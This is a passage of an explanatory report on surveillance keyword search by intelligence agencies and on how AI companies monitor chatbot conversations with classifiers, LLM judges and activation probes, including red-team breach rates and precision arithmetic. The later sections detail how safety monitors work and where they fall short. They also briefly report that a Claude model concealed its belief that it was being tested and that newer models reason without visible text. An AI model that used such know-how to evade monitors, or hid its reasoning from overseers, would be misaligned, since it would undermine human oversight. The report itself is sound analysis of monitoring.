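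Wallace and colleagues' phonetic engine scored 0.09 on phone calls, which is the relevant figure for interception. Their headline score of 0.23 is for broadcast news, where the recogniser got 24% of sounds wrong. False hits lower the score, so a system that found 37% of the terms would still score 0.09 if it made one false hit per term per hour.

*The SRI/OGI 2006 Spoken Term Detection System*, by Vergyri, Shafran and colleagues at SRI International and the OGI School of Science & Engineering, shows how much keyword search depends on recognising rare words. The recogniser's normal vocabulary covered more than 99% of the test speech. When the team cut it to the most common words, about 3.5% of the speech fell outside it. The word error rate rose by only four or five percentage points, but the search score fell by 0.1 to 0.2, and phone calls were affected most. A transcript can still be readable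 without a few rare words, but people usually search for those words.

### Why longer terms do better

Some terms are much easier to find than others, and a term's length matters more than any other feature of its spelling. In *Assessing Search Term Strength in Spoken Term Detection*, Harati Nejad Torbati and Picone took the 2006 results of BBN, IBM and SRI and tried to predict each term's error rate from its spelling alone. (Picone is very probably the man who had described RHINEHART to his NSA colleagues.) They wanted to build a tool like a password strength meter, so that users would know in advance which searches to trust.

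The time it takes to say a term was the most important predictor of search accuracy in all the data. Adding the number of syllables or letters hardly improved the prediction, since these mostly measure the same thing. A search can still find a long phrase such as "hydrogen peroxide" when the system gets a few sounds wrong, while a single mistake can turn "war" into another word.

The best prediction from a term's spelling had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual error rates, so spelling explains about a third of the variation. The rest depends on things the user can't tell from the term, such as the speaker and the line. Nicknames and slang are still harder to search for accurately because they tend to be short.

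The length of the search phrase also matters in newer systems, some of which skip the transcript and train one neural network to judge whether a typed phrase occurs in a stretch of audio. Yusuf and Saraçlar (2024) report in *Written Term Detection Improves Spoken Term Detection* that searching a speech recogniser's output is still more accurate overall, especially for short phrases, but that the direct approach tends to be more accurate for long ones. The two methods make different mistakes, so combining them improves accuracy for phrases of any length.

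### Languages with little data

Some languages have always been harder for the NSA than English. In 2012 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a programme called Babel to make keyword search work in languages that speech researchers had mostly ignored. Babel was meant for a situation Harper described, in which an agency suddenly has thousands of hours of speech in a language that has become important, few analysts understand it, and no speech technology exists for it. About 330 of the world's more than 7,000 languages have over a million speakers.

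Each year the research teams had to build a system for a "surprise" language, with a deadline of four weeks in the first year and one week in the last. Harper set a modest target, a score of at least 0.3. A system that finds 58% of the occurrences and makes one false hit per term per hour would just about reach it. Such a system would be a poor way to compile evidence, but it would greatly help an agency that otherwise has nobody to listen to the recordings.

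The teams beat that target early. *Score Normalization and System Combination for Improved Keyword Spotting* (Karakos, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013) gives the official first-year results of the team led by BBN. With around 100 hours of training speech per language, the team scored 0.47 in Pashto, 0.58 in Tagalog, 0.61 in Cantonese, 0.62 in Turkish and 0.63 in Vietnamese, that year's surprise language. These scores are much better than BBN's for Mandarin and Levantine seven years earlier, although the recordings and terms were different.

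A good part of the improvement came from adjusting and combining recognisers' scores rather than from recognising words more accurately. A recogniser's raw probabilities tend to be too high for some terms and too low for others, but the Babel teams had to apply a single cut-off to all of them. When Karakos and colleagues adjusted the scores so that a given value meant the same thing for every term, one system's result for Cantonese rose from 0.47 to 0.58, and results for the other four languages rose by about as much. Merging the results of several recognisers added another 0.04 to 0.10 to the best single system's result.

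Babel eventually covered 25 languages. *Low-Resource Speech Recognition and Keyword-Spotting* (Gales, Knill and Ragni, 2017), by Cambridge engineers who took part in Babel, describes systems that searched speech with word error rates between 30% and 70%. Some of their results with one standard set-up are below. The scores use the best cut-off, chosen after the fact, so a real user would get slightly lower scores.

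| Language | Word error rate | Search score |
|---|---|---|
| Dholuo | 46% | 0.55 |
| Amharic | 49% | 0.53 |
| Georgian | 49% | 0.60 |
| Guarani | 51% | 0.50 |
| Mongolian | 56% | 0.41 |
| Javanese | 60% | 0.36 |
| Igbo | 62% | 0.29 |

Keyword search could still be quite useful when half the words in a transcript were wrong, because the systems searched very large lattices, which keep the recogniser's less likely guesses. Search gets worse as recognition gets worse, and at a word error rate of around 60% it falls to the minimum Harper had set.

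Keyword search can improve even when transcription accuracy barely changes. For Pashto, Gales and colleagues added about 100 million words of web text to the half a million they had from transcripts. The word error rate fell only from 44.1% to 43.8%, but the search score for terms missing from the original vocabulary rose from 0.24 to 0.41.

For the last round, IARPA raised the target score to 0.6, with a word error rate below 50%. The Cambridge team's systems scored about 0.75 on the final surprise language and got roughly 36% of words wrong. So with 40 to 60 hours of transcribed speech, a lot of web text and a week's work, a team could get close to what BBN had achieved in English ten years earlier with 2,300 hours. NIST ran an open version of the surprise-language test for researchers outside the programme, using Vietnamese, Tamil and Swahili in the first three years. The last one was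 in the summer of 2016, according to NIST's *Open Keyword Search Evaluation* (2013). IARPA's later programme, MATERIAL, aimed to let people search foreign-language material in English. The second public test to come out of it, described in NIST's *OpenASR20 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2020), measured transcription.

### GCHQ's test on real intercepts

In all of these tests, researchers had recorded the calls openly. In 2009 GCHQ and the Security Service compared three commercial recognisers on intercepted calls. They used 56 hours of calls, mostly by people with Northern Irish accents, to train and test the systems. The SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group reported the results that December.

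| System | Word error rate | Words correct | After retuning (errors / correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBN (Byblos) | 63% | 42% | 60% / 45% |
| IBM (Attila) | 82% | 32% | 76% / 42% |
| SAIL Labs | 101% | 20% | Not retuned |

The word error rate can exceed 100% because it includes words that the software inserted. For every 100 words spoken, BBN's system inserted about five, IBM's 14 and SAIL's 21. After retuning, IBM's system got nearly as many words right as BBN's but inserted about 18. In a keyword search, it would probably have found almost as many real occurrences as BBN's and raised more false alarms.

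The comparison was not entirely fair, because GCHQ's staff had years of practice with Byblos, while the IBM engineer who helped to train Attila was new to the field. The Working Group recommended Byblos for pilot projects but thought it was too early to choose between the two systems on performance alone.

A sample in the report's appendix illustrates what such numbers mean. The speaker mentions Derry and expects a call on Thursday morning. Byblos, as delivered in 2007, transcribed this as near gibberish. After training on the intercepts, it got "call maybe" and "morning" right, but it missed "Derry" and "Thursday" and inserted the word "hospital", which nobody had said. A search for "Derry" or "Thursday" would have missed the passage, and a search for "hospital" would have produced a false match.

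Accuracy varied widely from word to word. Byblos recognised "craic", an Irish word for fun, in 94% of its 17 occurrences, and "Belfast" in about 70% of its 11. Both come from a list of the best-recognised words, so they are not typical, but they show that some words can be well worth searching for even when overall accuracy is 42%.

The Working Group blamed much of the poor accuracy on a mismatch between the calls and the recognisers' training data. The standard models were strongly biased towards American English. Even with American speakers, they did about 20 percentage points worse on the calls the NSA monitored for leaks than on public test recordings. Training on the right kind of call recovered about 13 of those points. The Northern Irish calls scored about 12 points below the trend for languages other than American English, so accent was not the only problem. The Group suspected the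 cause was that these recordings mixed both speakers together, whereas Babel's researchers had a separate recording of each speaker.

The obvious remedy was more training data, but people had to transcribe the intercepts by hand at about £1,500 per hour of speech, so a collection of 300 to 400 hours would cost around half a million pounds. With that much data, the Group expected word error rates of 30% to 40%. It doubted that the technology of the time could ever get more than about 80% of words right on intercepted calls.

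### Finding phone numbers in a useless transcript

By then GCHQ had been using Byblos for about five years, although it considered the unaided transcripts worthless. It made the system useful with what the Working Group called language-model biasing.

"Two" and "to" sound the same, so a recogniser can separate them only by how likely each is in ordinary talk. If "to" is 30 times as common, the recogniser will write "to" unless the words around it strongly suggest a number. An agency that wants phone numbers can set the software to treat every digit as, say, 100 times more likely than it really is. The recogniser will then write "two", including in many places where the speaker said "to", so the transcript as a whole gets even worse. But a phone number is a long run of digits, and ordinary speech rarely contains ten words in a row that could all pass for numbers. The software can therefore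 get several digits wrong and still detect that somebody is reading out a number.

GCHQ first tried to detect spoken phone numbers in the calls of Caribbean drug runners. BBN's default model had a word error rate of over 100% on those calls, but GCHQ could still use it to detect the numbers "with high reliability". The Working Group gives no figures for this, its most striking claim. Several more number detectors followed. One recognised the digits well enough for GCHQ to pass the numbers themselves to analysts, instead of only flagging that a call contained one.

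It had less success with other keywords. GCHQ had only one such detector in operation, partly because it had "difficulty in persuading analysts to propose suitable search strings". The Group expected the benefit to remain small in the short term compared with that of other tools, such as software that identifies the speaker.

I would not expect the trick to work as well for most watch lists. Phone numbers are close to an ideal target because they are long, have a fixed form and use only about ten words. Judging by the Babel results, a recogniser that gets 63% of words wrong would score around 0.3 on an ordinary mixture of terms. Knowing the terms in advance also helped the Babel teams much less. Karakos and colleagues' systems could add the search terms to their dictionaries and raise the terms' probabilities before processing the audio, but the combined scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.03.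 Their recognisers were far better than GCHQ's default model, so the bias had fewer errors to correct.

The hints that Barreiros and colleagues gave Whisper are a modern version of the same technique, with a similar risk of false hits. To limit the number of invented words, they gave Whisper only the five most likely terms when working with their own recordings, and compared the transcript made with hints to one made without.

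### Recent tests of keywords and languages

Researchers who test today's recognisers on keywords mostly use other measures, so one can't directly compare a current system with BBN's 0.83. *Contextual Earnings-22* (2026), a test in which each recording comes with a list of important words, scores systems by precision and recall on that list. It was designed around the observation that recent recognisers can have very similar word error rates and still differ substantially in how well they recognise the listed words. Vergyri and colleagues had found the same gap by shrinking their vocabulary. A company that chose a recogniser for monitoring by its overall error rate could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

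*KeyASRBench* (2026) is stricter and requires the transcript to contain the whole phrase. If the speaker says "GPT-4o" and the transcript reads "GPT-4", the recogniser gets no credit, because the missing "o" changes which product is named. The keyword error rate counts both missing and extra occurrences of the chosen phrases, and like the ordinary word error rate it can exceed 100%. Neither approach suits every purpose. For someone looking for any mention of OpenAI's models, "GPT-4" would be enough, just as "detonators" would be for the analyst in the earlier example.

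Accuracy still differs greatly between languages. *Bemba Speech Translation* (2025) reports that a small, unmodified version of Whisper had a word error rate of 157.5% on Bemba, a language of Zambia. That is more than three errors for every two words spoken, and much worse than the weakest system in GCHQ's test. A larger model would presumably do better, and training on Bemba speech improved the translations considerably. But a provider that ran the unmodified model on its Bemba voice chats would be searching text that had almost nothing to do with what people said. It would miss far more keywords and raise far more false alarms for those users than for English speakers.

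Very little data may be enough to improve a search for a short list of words. *Towards hate speech detection in low-resource languages* (2023) describes a keyword search for hate speech in Swahili and Wolof. The recogniser had already learned general patterns of speech from half a million hours of untranscribed recordings in 128 languages, including Swahili but not Wolof. The researchers then trained it further on transcribed speech in the target language, and found that as little as five minutes was enough to improve keyword search. At the £1,500 an hour that the British agencies were paying in 2009, five minutes of transcription would have cost £125.

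## Choosing what to look for: word lists, classifiers and models that read meaning

An analyst who wants software to find calls about bombs has to decide which words those calls are likely to contain. Picone suggested obvious terms like "detonator", indirect ones like "hydrogen peroxide", places ("Baghdad") and people ("Musharaf", meaning Pervez Musharraf, then president of Pakistan). He attributed the tool's success to good speech processing combined with what analysts already knew about their targets.

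An obvious term like "detonator" hardly ever comes up in ordinary conversation, so a hit deserves attention, but most calls about a bomb won't include the word. An indirect term like "Baghdad" probably comes up in many of the calls that matter, and also in a huge number of everyday calls between Iraqis.

GCHQ, as mentioned earlier, had trouble getting its analysts to propose any search terms. The NSA's *Finding Nuggets — Quickly — in a Heap of Voice Collection* (2011), an internal article by a technical director at the agency's Texas site, suggests one reason. The author admits that, before working with the language technology staff, their only response to the idea of keyword search was "what's a keyword?" Even simple words can return irrelevant results. An employee of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, told a parliamentary inquiry that the service once entered "bomb" and got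 a lot of rubbish, because the term also matched "sexbomb".

A longer word would fix that particular problem, but the following invented sentences show one that better spelling can't fix:

- "I've got the detonator, and on Friday they'll be sorry they laughed at me."
- "The news said the detonator failed on Friday, so nobody on the train got hurt."
- "In chapter nine, Marta hides the detonator and waits for Friday."

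A list containing "detonator" flags the threat, the news discussion and the novel, even if it also requires "Friday". Excluding sentences that contain "news" or "chapter" would separate the threat from the other two, but it would miss threats that mention the news. The list would also miss "After Friday, nobody in that office will ever laugh at me again", which may be the most worrying of the four.

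The sentences differ in who is speaking, about whom, and whether the events are real. The Texas article lists what an analyst needs to know to judge a speaker's intent: vocabulary, but also tone, accent, mood, religious and political beliefs, nationality, type of phone, calling habits, associates and location.

Word lists still helped the NSA because analysts mostly used them on traffic that had already been narrowed down. The Persian-language analysts who found an important call by searching for "America" were searching their own counterterrorism traffic, and the call mattered because of who was on the line. The same search across all of ChatGPT's conversations would be useless. The agency's goal was also modest. The NSA's *Brown Bag Presentation* (2005), an invitation to a staff talk about RHINEHART, gave the aim as spending less time listening and more time evaluating and reporting. A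 list can achieve that even if most of its hits are worthless, as long as they are useful more often than calls picked at random.

### Ranking calls by what analysts chose before

Picone's office was working on a way to choose calls without a word list. Software would predict which calls an analyst would want, based on the analyst's past choices, the content of each call and data about the call. The office called this Intelligence Value Estimation, and Picone compared it to the way Amazon predicts what its customers will buy. He asked his colleagues to imagine arriving at work to find the five calls most in need of transcription at the top of the queue.

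He didn't explain the method, but the general approach is well known. If an analyst has opened 500 cuts and transcribed 40 of them, the software looks for features more common among the 40 than among the other 460, such as certain words, a dialect or a time of day. It then moves new cuts with those features up the queue. A threat that contains no listed word could reach the top because it resembles earlier threats.

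The weakness is that past choices define what counts as interesting. A kind of plot that no analyst has come across will probably get a low score. Nobody opens low-scoring calls, so the software may never get the example that would correct it.

Picone also wrote that these tools could let the NSA increase collection by orders of magnitude without putting more strain on its analysts. Better ranking would therefore save analysts time without protecting people from having their calls collected.

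It is not publicly known whether the NSA finished Intelligence Value Estimation. But The Intercept reported that the agency's 2011 classification guide lists its speech software's ability to sort and prioritise audio for linguists as unclassified. The exact settings are highly classified because the NSA tuned them on real intercepts.

Phillip Rogaway, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, thought this kind of ranking was much more troubling than keyword search, which he called probably the "least of our problems". He warned that the NSA might flag a person for no reason that a human could understand beyond "his corpus of discourse resembles those of others whom we thought interesting". It might also flag someone for sounding different from most people. He argued that if nobody can tell what triggers the system, people can only try to behave like everyone else.

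With a word list, an analyst can at least point to the word that caused a call to be flagged, even if it's a poor reason, and a supervisor can remove that word from the list. Rogaway was describing what the NSA might do, and an analyst who listens to a flagged call can still discard it. But the analyst can't tell from listening why the software picked that caller over others. Picone's office was also planning tools to sort calls by dialect and gender. If a ranking system had learned to favour one dialect, the analyst would see a queue full of people who spoke it without knowing why.

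### Who controls the list

The organisation that runs a monitoring system doesn't always choose what the system looks for. From 2005 the NSA supplied the BND with search terms for its listening station in Bad Aibling, southern Germany. The terms that BND witnesses described were phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers rather than ordinary words. Meister reports in *German Federal Intelligence Service BND Violates Laws And Constitution By The Dozen* that the BND fetched the terms from an NSA server several times a day. There were about 14 million of them, and the BND passed the hits to the NSA automatically.

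The BND did check the terms first. Its employees told the parliamentary inquiry that software removed German phone numbers and email addresses ending in .de, then foreign numbers and addresses that the BND knew Germans were using. A last filter removed terms that conflicted with German interests, a category the witnesses wouldn't explain in public.

These filters were designed to protect Germans, and other Europeans had much less protection. In 2005 an employee noticed search terms for the European defence companies EADS and Eurocopter. In August 2013, soon after Snowden's first leaks, a manager asked a technician to check the internet search terms then in use, which nobody had done systematically since 2005. Within about four weeks he found some 2,000 suspicious terms. The BND's president reportedly told a closed hearing that almost all of them were email addresses of European politicians,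 EU institutions and government agencies. A second search that month led the BND to switch off tens of thousands more.

None of this proves that the NSA was stealing business secrets. One of the addresses reportedly belonged to an Airbus employee who applied for arms export licences, and the agency may have been looking for illegal exports. The BND couldn't tell, because an email address doesn't show why somebody put it on a list. According to Meister, Andrea Voßhoff, then Germany's data protection commissioner, found that the BND had used terms it couldn't examine because it lacked background information. In 2015 the BND finally demanded a reason for every internet term, and it stopped using the NSA's internet terms for about six months until it received those reasons.

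The people who run a plain list can find it as hard to understand as the ranking software that worried Rogaway. The BND could see exactly which address had matched, but it often did not know what the owner had done to attract attention.

AI companies also use other organisations' lists and classifiers. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) mentions blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and a classifier from Thorn, an American child-protection group. Hardly anyone objects to the purpose, finding child sexual abuse material, but the provider is still acting on another organisation's judgments.

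### A written policy in place of a list

For most other subjects, an AI company starts with a written policy. OpenAI's policies prohibit, among other things, scams, dangerous challenges for minors and the promotion of suicide or eating disorders. OpenAI publishes these rules, while the NSA kept its word lists secret. Users can read what the company forbids, but they can't find out how suspicious a message has to look before the software flags it.

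Several kinds of software can apply such a policy to a conversation.

| Method | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | A text or an index of speech | The places where a listed word occurs |
| Small moderation classifier | A message, image or recording | A score for each forbidden category |
| Constitutional Classifier | The user's message and the model's reply | A score that can stop the reply |
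| Language model as judge | The policy and as much of the conversation as the provider supplies | A verdict, with reasons if the provider asks for them |
| Probe | Numbers inside the model as it reads and writes | A running score |
| Activity translator | The same internal numbers | A description in ordinary language |

### Small moderation classifiers

A moderation classifier learns from labelled examples. Given a new message, it might return 0.9 for violence and 0.02 for fraud, and the provider chooses what score triggers action. Because the classifier is trained on whole passages, it can learn that "detonator" is usually harmless in a news report, if its training examples included enough news reports.

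OpenAI runs classifiers on text, images and audio in real time. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse*, the company's experts review a child abuse case only when a classifier has flagged it. They will never see what the classifiers miss unless a report reaches them another way.

Small classifiers need little enough computing power to run on everything, but companies rarely publish their error rates. When OpenAI released a new classifier for child abuse images in November 2026, it also published how it had evaluated the tool. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, called this a rare move. Online platforms had been relying on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find previously unidentified abuse images. Much like the BND, a provider that uses one of those classifiers can see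 what the tool flagged but can't check how the tool works.

The new classifier's figures are for images, so they aren't evidence about conversations, but they illustrate how to interpret such figures. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool and find roughly as many abusive ones. Flagged images were also about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first result. If the number of flags falls from 100 to 52 and the number of abusive images found stays the same, precision rises by a factor of 100/52, or about 1.9, though the precision itself can't be calculated from these figures.

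Three companies that tried the classifier early reported different measures. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, a precision figure for the easiest cases. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, a recall figure for one type of image. These figures can't be combined into an overall error rate, because each company had its own images and definition of success.

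### Classifiers trained from written rules

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules about which content is acceptable. The rules mainly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model then produced example conversations with acceptable and unacceptable content, and the researchers trained classifiers on them. If the rules allow thrillers, for example, the model can write many harmless scenes with a detonator in them. When the rules change, the company can generate new examples without waiting for real users to supply them.

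The first version used one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the pair raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude's users. That is about 19 conversations, so the true figure could easily be a third higher or lower. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

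*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the message and the reply together, because a reply can seem harmless without the question. The classifier scores the user's message first and then keeps scoring as the model writes, so it can stop a reply partway through.

Reading everything together used about 50% more computation than the earlier pair, so the team put a smaller classifier, about a third the size, in front of the larger one. The small classifier checks all the traffic and passes on about 10%. It can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check.

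If the large classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the small one costs about 0.33. Running the small one on every conversation and the large one on a tenth of them costs an average of about 0.43 per conversation. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that, so any further big saving had to come from this first stage.

Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for biology. A fast classifier first determines only whether the text is related to biology. If it is, the text goes to a second check that takes more computation. The classifier does roughly the job of a good word list, finding the topic and leaving the second check to assess the meaning.

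### Language models as judges

A general language model can act as a monitor without special training. The provider gives it the policy and the conversation and asks whether the conversation breaks the rules. Given enough of the conversation, the model can work out that Marta is a character in a novel. It can also give reasons for its verdict, which partly answers Rogaway's objection because a reviewer can compare them with the text. However, the stated reasons may not be what led the model to its verdict.

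A monitor that reads text can also delay a reply or an AI agent's tool use until it has finished checking. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), such monitors can be precise, but frequent checks make the system slower and more expensive to run.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap model at the time, to classify users' messages, and compared it with detectors that read the main model's internal activity. The detectors did at least as well at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers measured performance with a combined error score that gave most weight to false alarms, so the detectors didn't necessarily catch more misuse.

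Combining the detector with Gemini gave the lowest error. The system used the detector's result when its score was very high or very low, and sent the 8% of cases in between to Gemini. The improvement over either method alone is uncertain, because the error bars were wide. But the combination clearly takes much less compute than running Gemini on every message, since Gemini has to read only about one in twelve.

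### Probes that read the model's internal activity

The detectors in Google's test are called probes. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces thousands of internal numbers for each one. A probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In the simplest version, a linear probe, the formula is:

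probability of harm = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of internal numbers, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any total into a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 50%, a total of 2 gives 88%, and a total of −4 gives about 2%.

A probe applied to each token separately could react to a single alarming one, as a word list does. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the totals over 16 tokens during training. Suppose "detonator" gets a total of 8, which alone would put the probability of harm near 100%, and the 15 tokens around it each get −2. The average is −1.4, which lowers the probability to about 20%. The probe flags text only when the evidence of harm continues over several tokens. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, which needs less memory.

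The training labels caused another difficulty because each one applied to a whole conversation. Two conversations may start with the same innocent question and only one may turn dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The team weighted each position in proportion to *e* raised to the power of its averaged total, so a position with a total of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. The probe could then score the opening as harmless without a penalty, but it was penalised heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

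A probe adds almost no computation because it uses internal numbers the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimated about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized model, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Anthropic's final system therefore runs a probe on everything. When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the conversation, and the system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −2, the result is −0.35, which converts to a probability of 41%.

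The team compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Share of real queries refused | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 28 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

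Anthropic ran the final system in the background on real traffic for a month. Out of every 10,000 queries, the probe passed about 550 to the classifier, and the system would have refused five. The false-positive rate therefore can't be much above 0.05%, and it is lower if some of those refusals would have been correct.

This 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% refused by Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which is the fair comparison. They compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look sevenfold. The two designs in between refused fewer queries than the final one. The final system's clear advantage is its lower cost. If the older design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the new one would add less than 1%.

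The breach rates come from people Anthropic recruited to attack the system. An attack counted as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testers found 13 serious breaches in the first design and one in 198,000 attempts on the last. At the first design's rate, they would have found about four in the last. The improvement is encouraging, but with so few breaches it could partly be luck. The tests also don't measure recall among real users with dangerous aims, because nobody knows how many there were.

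Researchers disagree about how accurate probes are on their own. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests on stored attacks, a probe beat the smaller classifier and nearly matched the larger one. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes outperformed three general language models used as judges, all now old, and some small "guard models", which are language models trained to detect harmful text. But *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) treats it as well known that probes alone are less accurate than classifiers based on language models.

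The choice of comparison explains part of this, because a classifier trained for the task is harder to outperform than a prompted general model. The subject probably matters too, because attackers and defenders in computer security ask very similar questions, and a probe may detect a dangerous topic more easily than a dangerous purpose. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than their classifiers did.

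A probe is tied to the AI model it was built for, much as speech models were tied to their recognisers. The SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group complained that a speech model built for one recogniser could not run on another, which was one of GCHQ's reasons for choosing the same system as the NSA. Only someone who can see inside the AI model can use a probe, and the provider must build it into the software that runs the model, or checking every token becomes too slow to be practical.

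### Turning internal activity into text

A probe produces only a number, which is close to what Rogaway feared. Anthropic's researchers have been working on a more readable alternative. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a set of internal numbers in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, which is harder to achieve if the description leaves out something important.

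This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, but they became more informative as it went on. They also helped Anthropic discover that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In an auditing exercise, AI agents that could read the descriptions were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These results are promising, but they don't show how often the method would flag ordinary traffic by mistake. The method must also take far more compute than a probe, since it needs two extra copies of the model.

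The descriptions can also reveal what the model has inferred about the user from the conversation, such as gender or occupation, even though the tool is meant for watching the model.

Anthropic has started using monitors of this kind on its models in production. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained in December why they had become a priority. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only their output and written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey's example was Claude Mythos 5.2, which was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. But Anthropic's team does not yet consider the new monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Even the much simpler weapons probe has a second classifier behind it.

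### The user's intent and the model's output

Anthropic's weapons classifiers look for dangerous answers, and the monitors that Lindsey describes look for misbehaviour by the model. Finding a dangerous user is a separate task. The person who has "got the detonator" might tell this to a chatbot, which urges him to put it down and call for help. A check on the output should let that harmless reply through, but the police may still need to see the conversation. If Marta's author asks for realistic bomb chemistry for chapter nine, the author means no harm, but someone else could use accurate instructions to make a bomb. The provider should withhold the chemistry but take no action against the author.

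Companies differ in which side of the conversation they check. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, Google's probes check only what the user writes, while Anthropic's system evaluates the message and the reply together. Google's approach can flag a message before the model replies, but the message doesn't show how much the reply will reveal. For child abuse, OpenAI checks individual prompts and also uses classifiers that take the context into account.

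A model's output is easier to test than a user's sincerity. Cunningham and colleagues judged whether an attack had succeeded by having a language model write a list of criteria for each forbidden question and count how many the reply met. Nobody can write such a list for sincerity. The provider of a typed chat gets only some of the clues that the NSA's Texas analyst wanted: the vocabulary, and perhaps the type of device, a rough location and a history of earlier chats. It gets no tone of voice or accent, and it usually doesn't know who the user's associates are.

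In computer security, even a perfect reading of a request may not show whether it is legitimate. An attacker and a company's own security tester may use exactly the same words to ask a model to find weak points in the company's website. The only difference is whether the company has given permission.

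## False alarms when dangerous conversations are rare

In the earlier example, 2% of conversations contained a threat, and a reviewer found 15 real ones among 64 flags. Threats are much rarer in most of the traffic that agencies and AI companies search. If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, even software much more accurate than the example's will raise over 100 false alarms for each real threat it finds.

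### The formula for precision

Call the base rate *p*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. A share *p* of all conversations is dangerous and the software flags a share *r* of those, so correct flags make up *pr* of all conversations. The harmless share is 1 − *p*, and the software flags a share *f* of it by mistake. Precision is therefore:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 100 million conversations are dangerous, or one in 100,000. If its monitoring software has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it correctly flags 900 dangerous conversations and wrongly flags about 100,000 of the 99,999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous, is 900/100,900, or about 0.9%, even though it leaves 99.9% of harmless conversations unflagged.

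When *p* is very small, 1 − *p* is almost 1, and the ratio of correct to false flags is roughly *p* × *r*/*f*. Reducing false positives can therefore improve precision more than raising recall. Perfect recall would add only 100 correct flags and raise precision to about 1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise it to about 8%. For half the flags to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless conversations.

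Anthropic's weapons classifier wrongly refused at most about 0.05% of queries. Even at that low rate, 100 million conversations would produce about 50,000 false flags.

### Adding a second check

Suppose the provider runs a second check on the flagged conversations, with the same 90% recall but a false-positive rate of 1%. It keeps 810 of the 900 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 of the 100,000 harmless ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%, but the two checks together find 81% of the dangerous conversations, compared with 90% for the first check alone.

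This calculation assumes that the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first, which is unlikely. A false-positive rate of 1% might be accurate for ordinary conversations, but the harmless conversations that reach the second check are the ones that look most dangerous, such as the novelist's scene with the detonator.

Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 false flags come from fiction that both checks tend to misclassify, and the second check wrongly confirms half of those flags. That leaves 5,000 false flags from fiction and another 900 from everything else. Precision is now about 12%.

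Shared mistakes do less damage to recall. If the second check misses only conversations that the first already missed, it loses none of the 900. But a dangerous conversation that the first check misses never reaches the second, so improving the second check can't recover it.

The second check therefore helps most when it uses information that the first doesn't, such as the rest of the conversation or the user's earlier chats. A larger model that reads only the same sentence may well also mistakenly flag a line from a novel.

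### How the number of reviewers sets the threshold

In practice, the score at which a provider flags a conversation depends on how many reviewers it has. Suppose the 100 million conversations arrive every day and each reviewer can read 100 flagged ones a day, at about five minutes each.

| Set-up | Dangerous conversations flagged | False flags | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
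| One check | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% | 1,009 |
| One check, stricter threshold | 500 | 2,000 | 20% | 25 |
| Two checks, independent mistakes | 810 | 1,000 | 45% | 18 |
| Two checks, shared mistakes | 810 | 5,900 | 12% | 67 |

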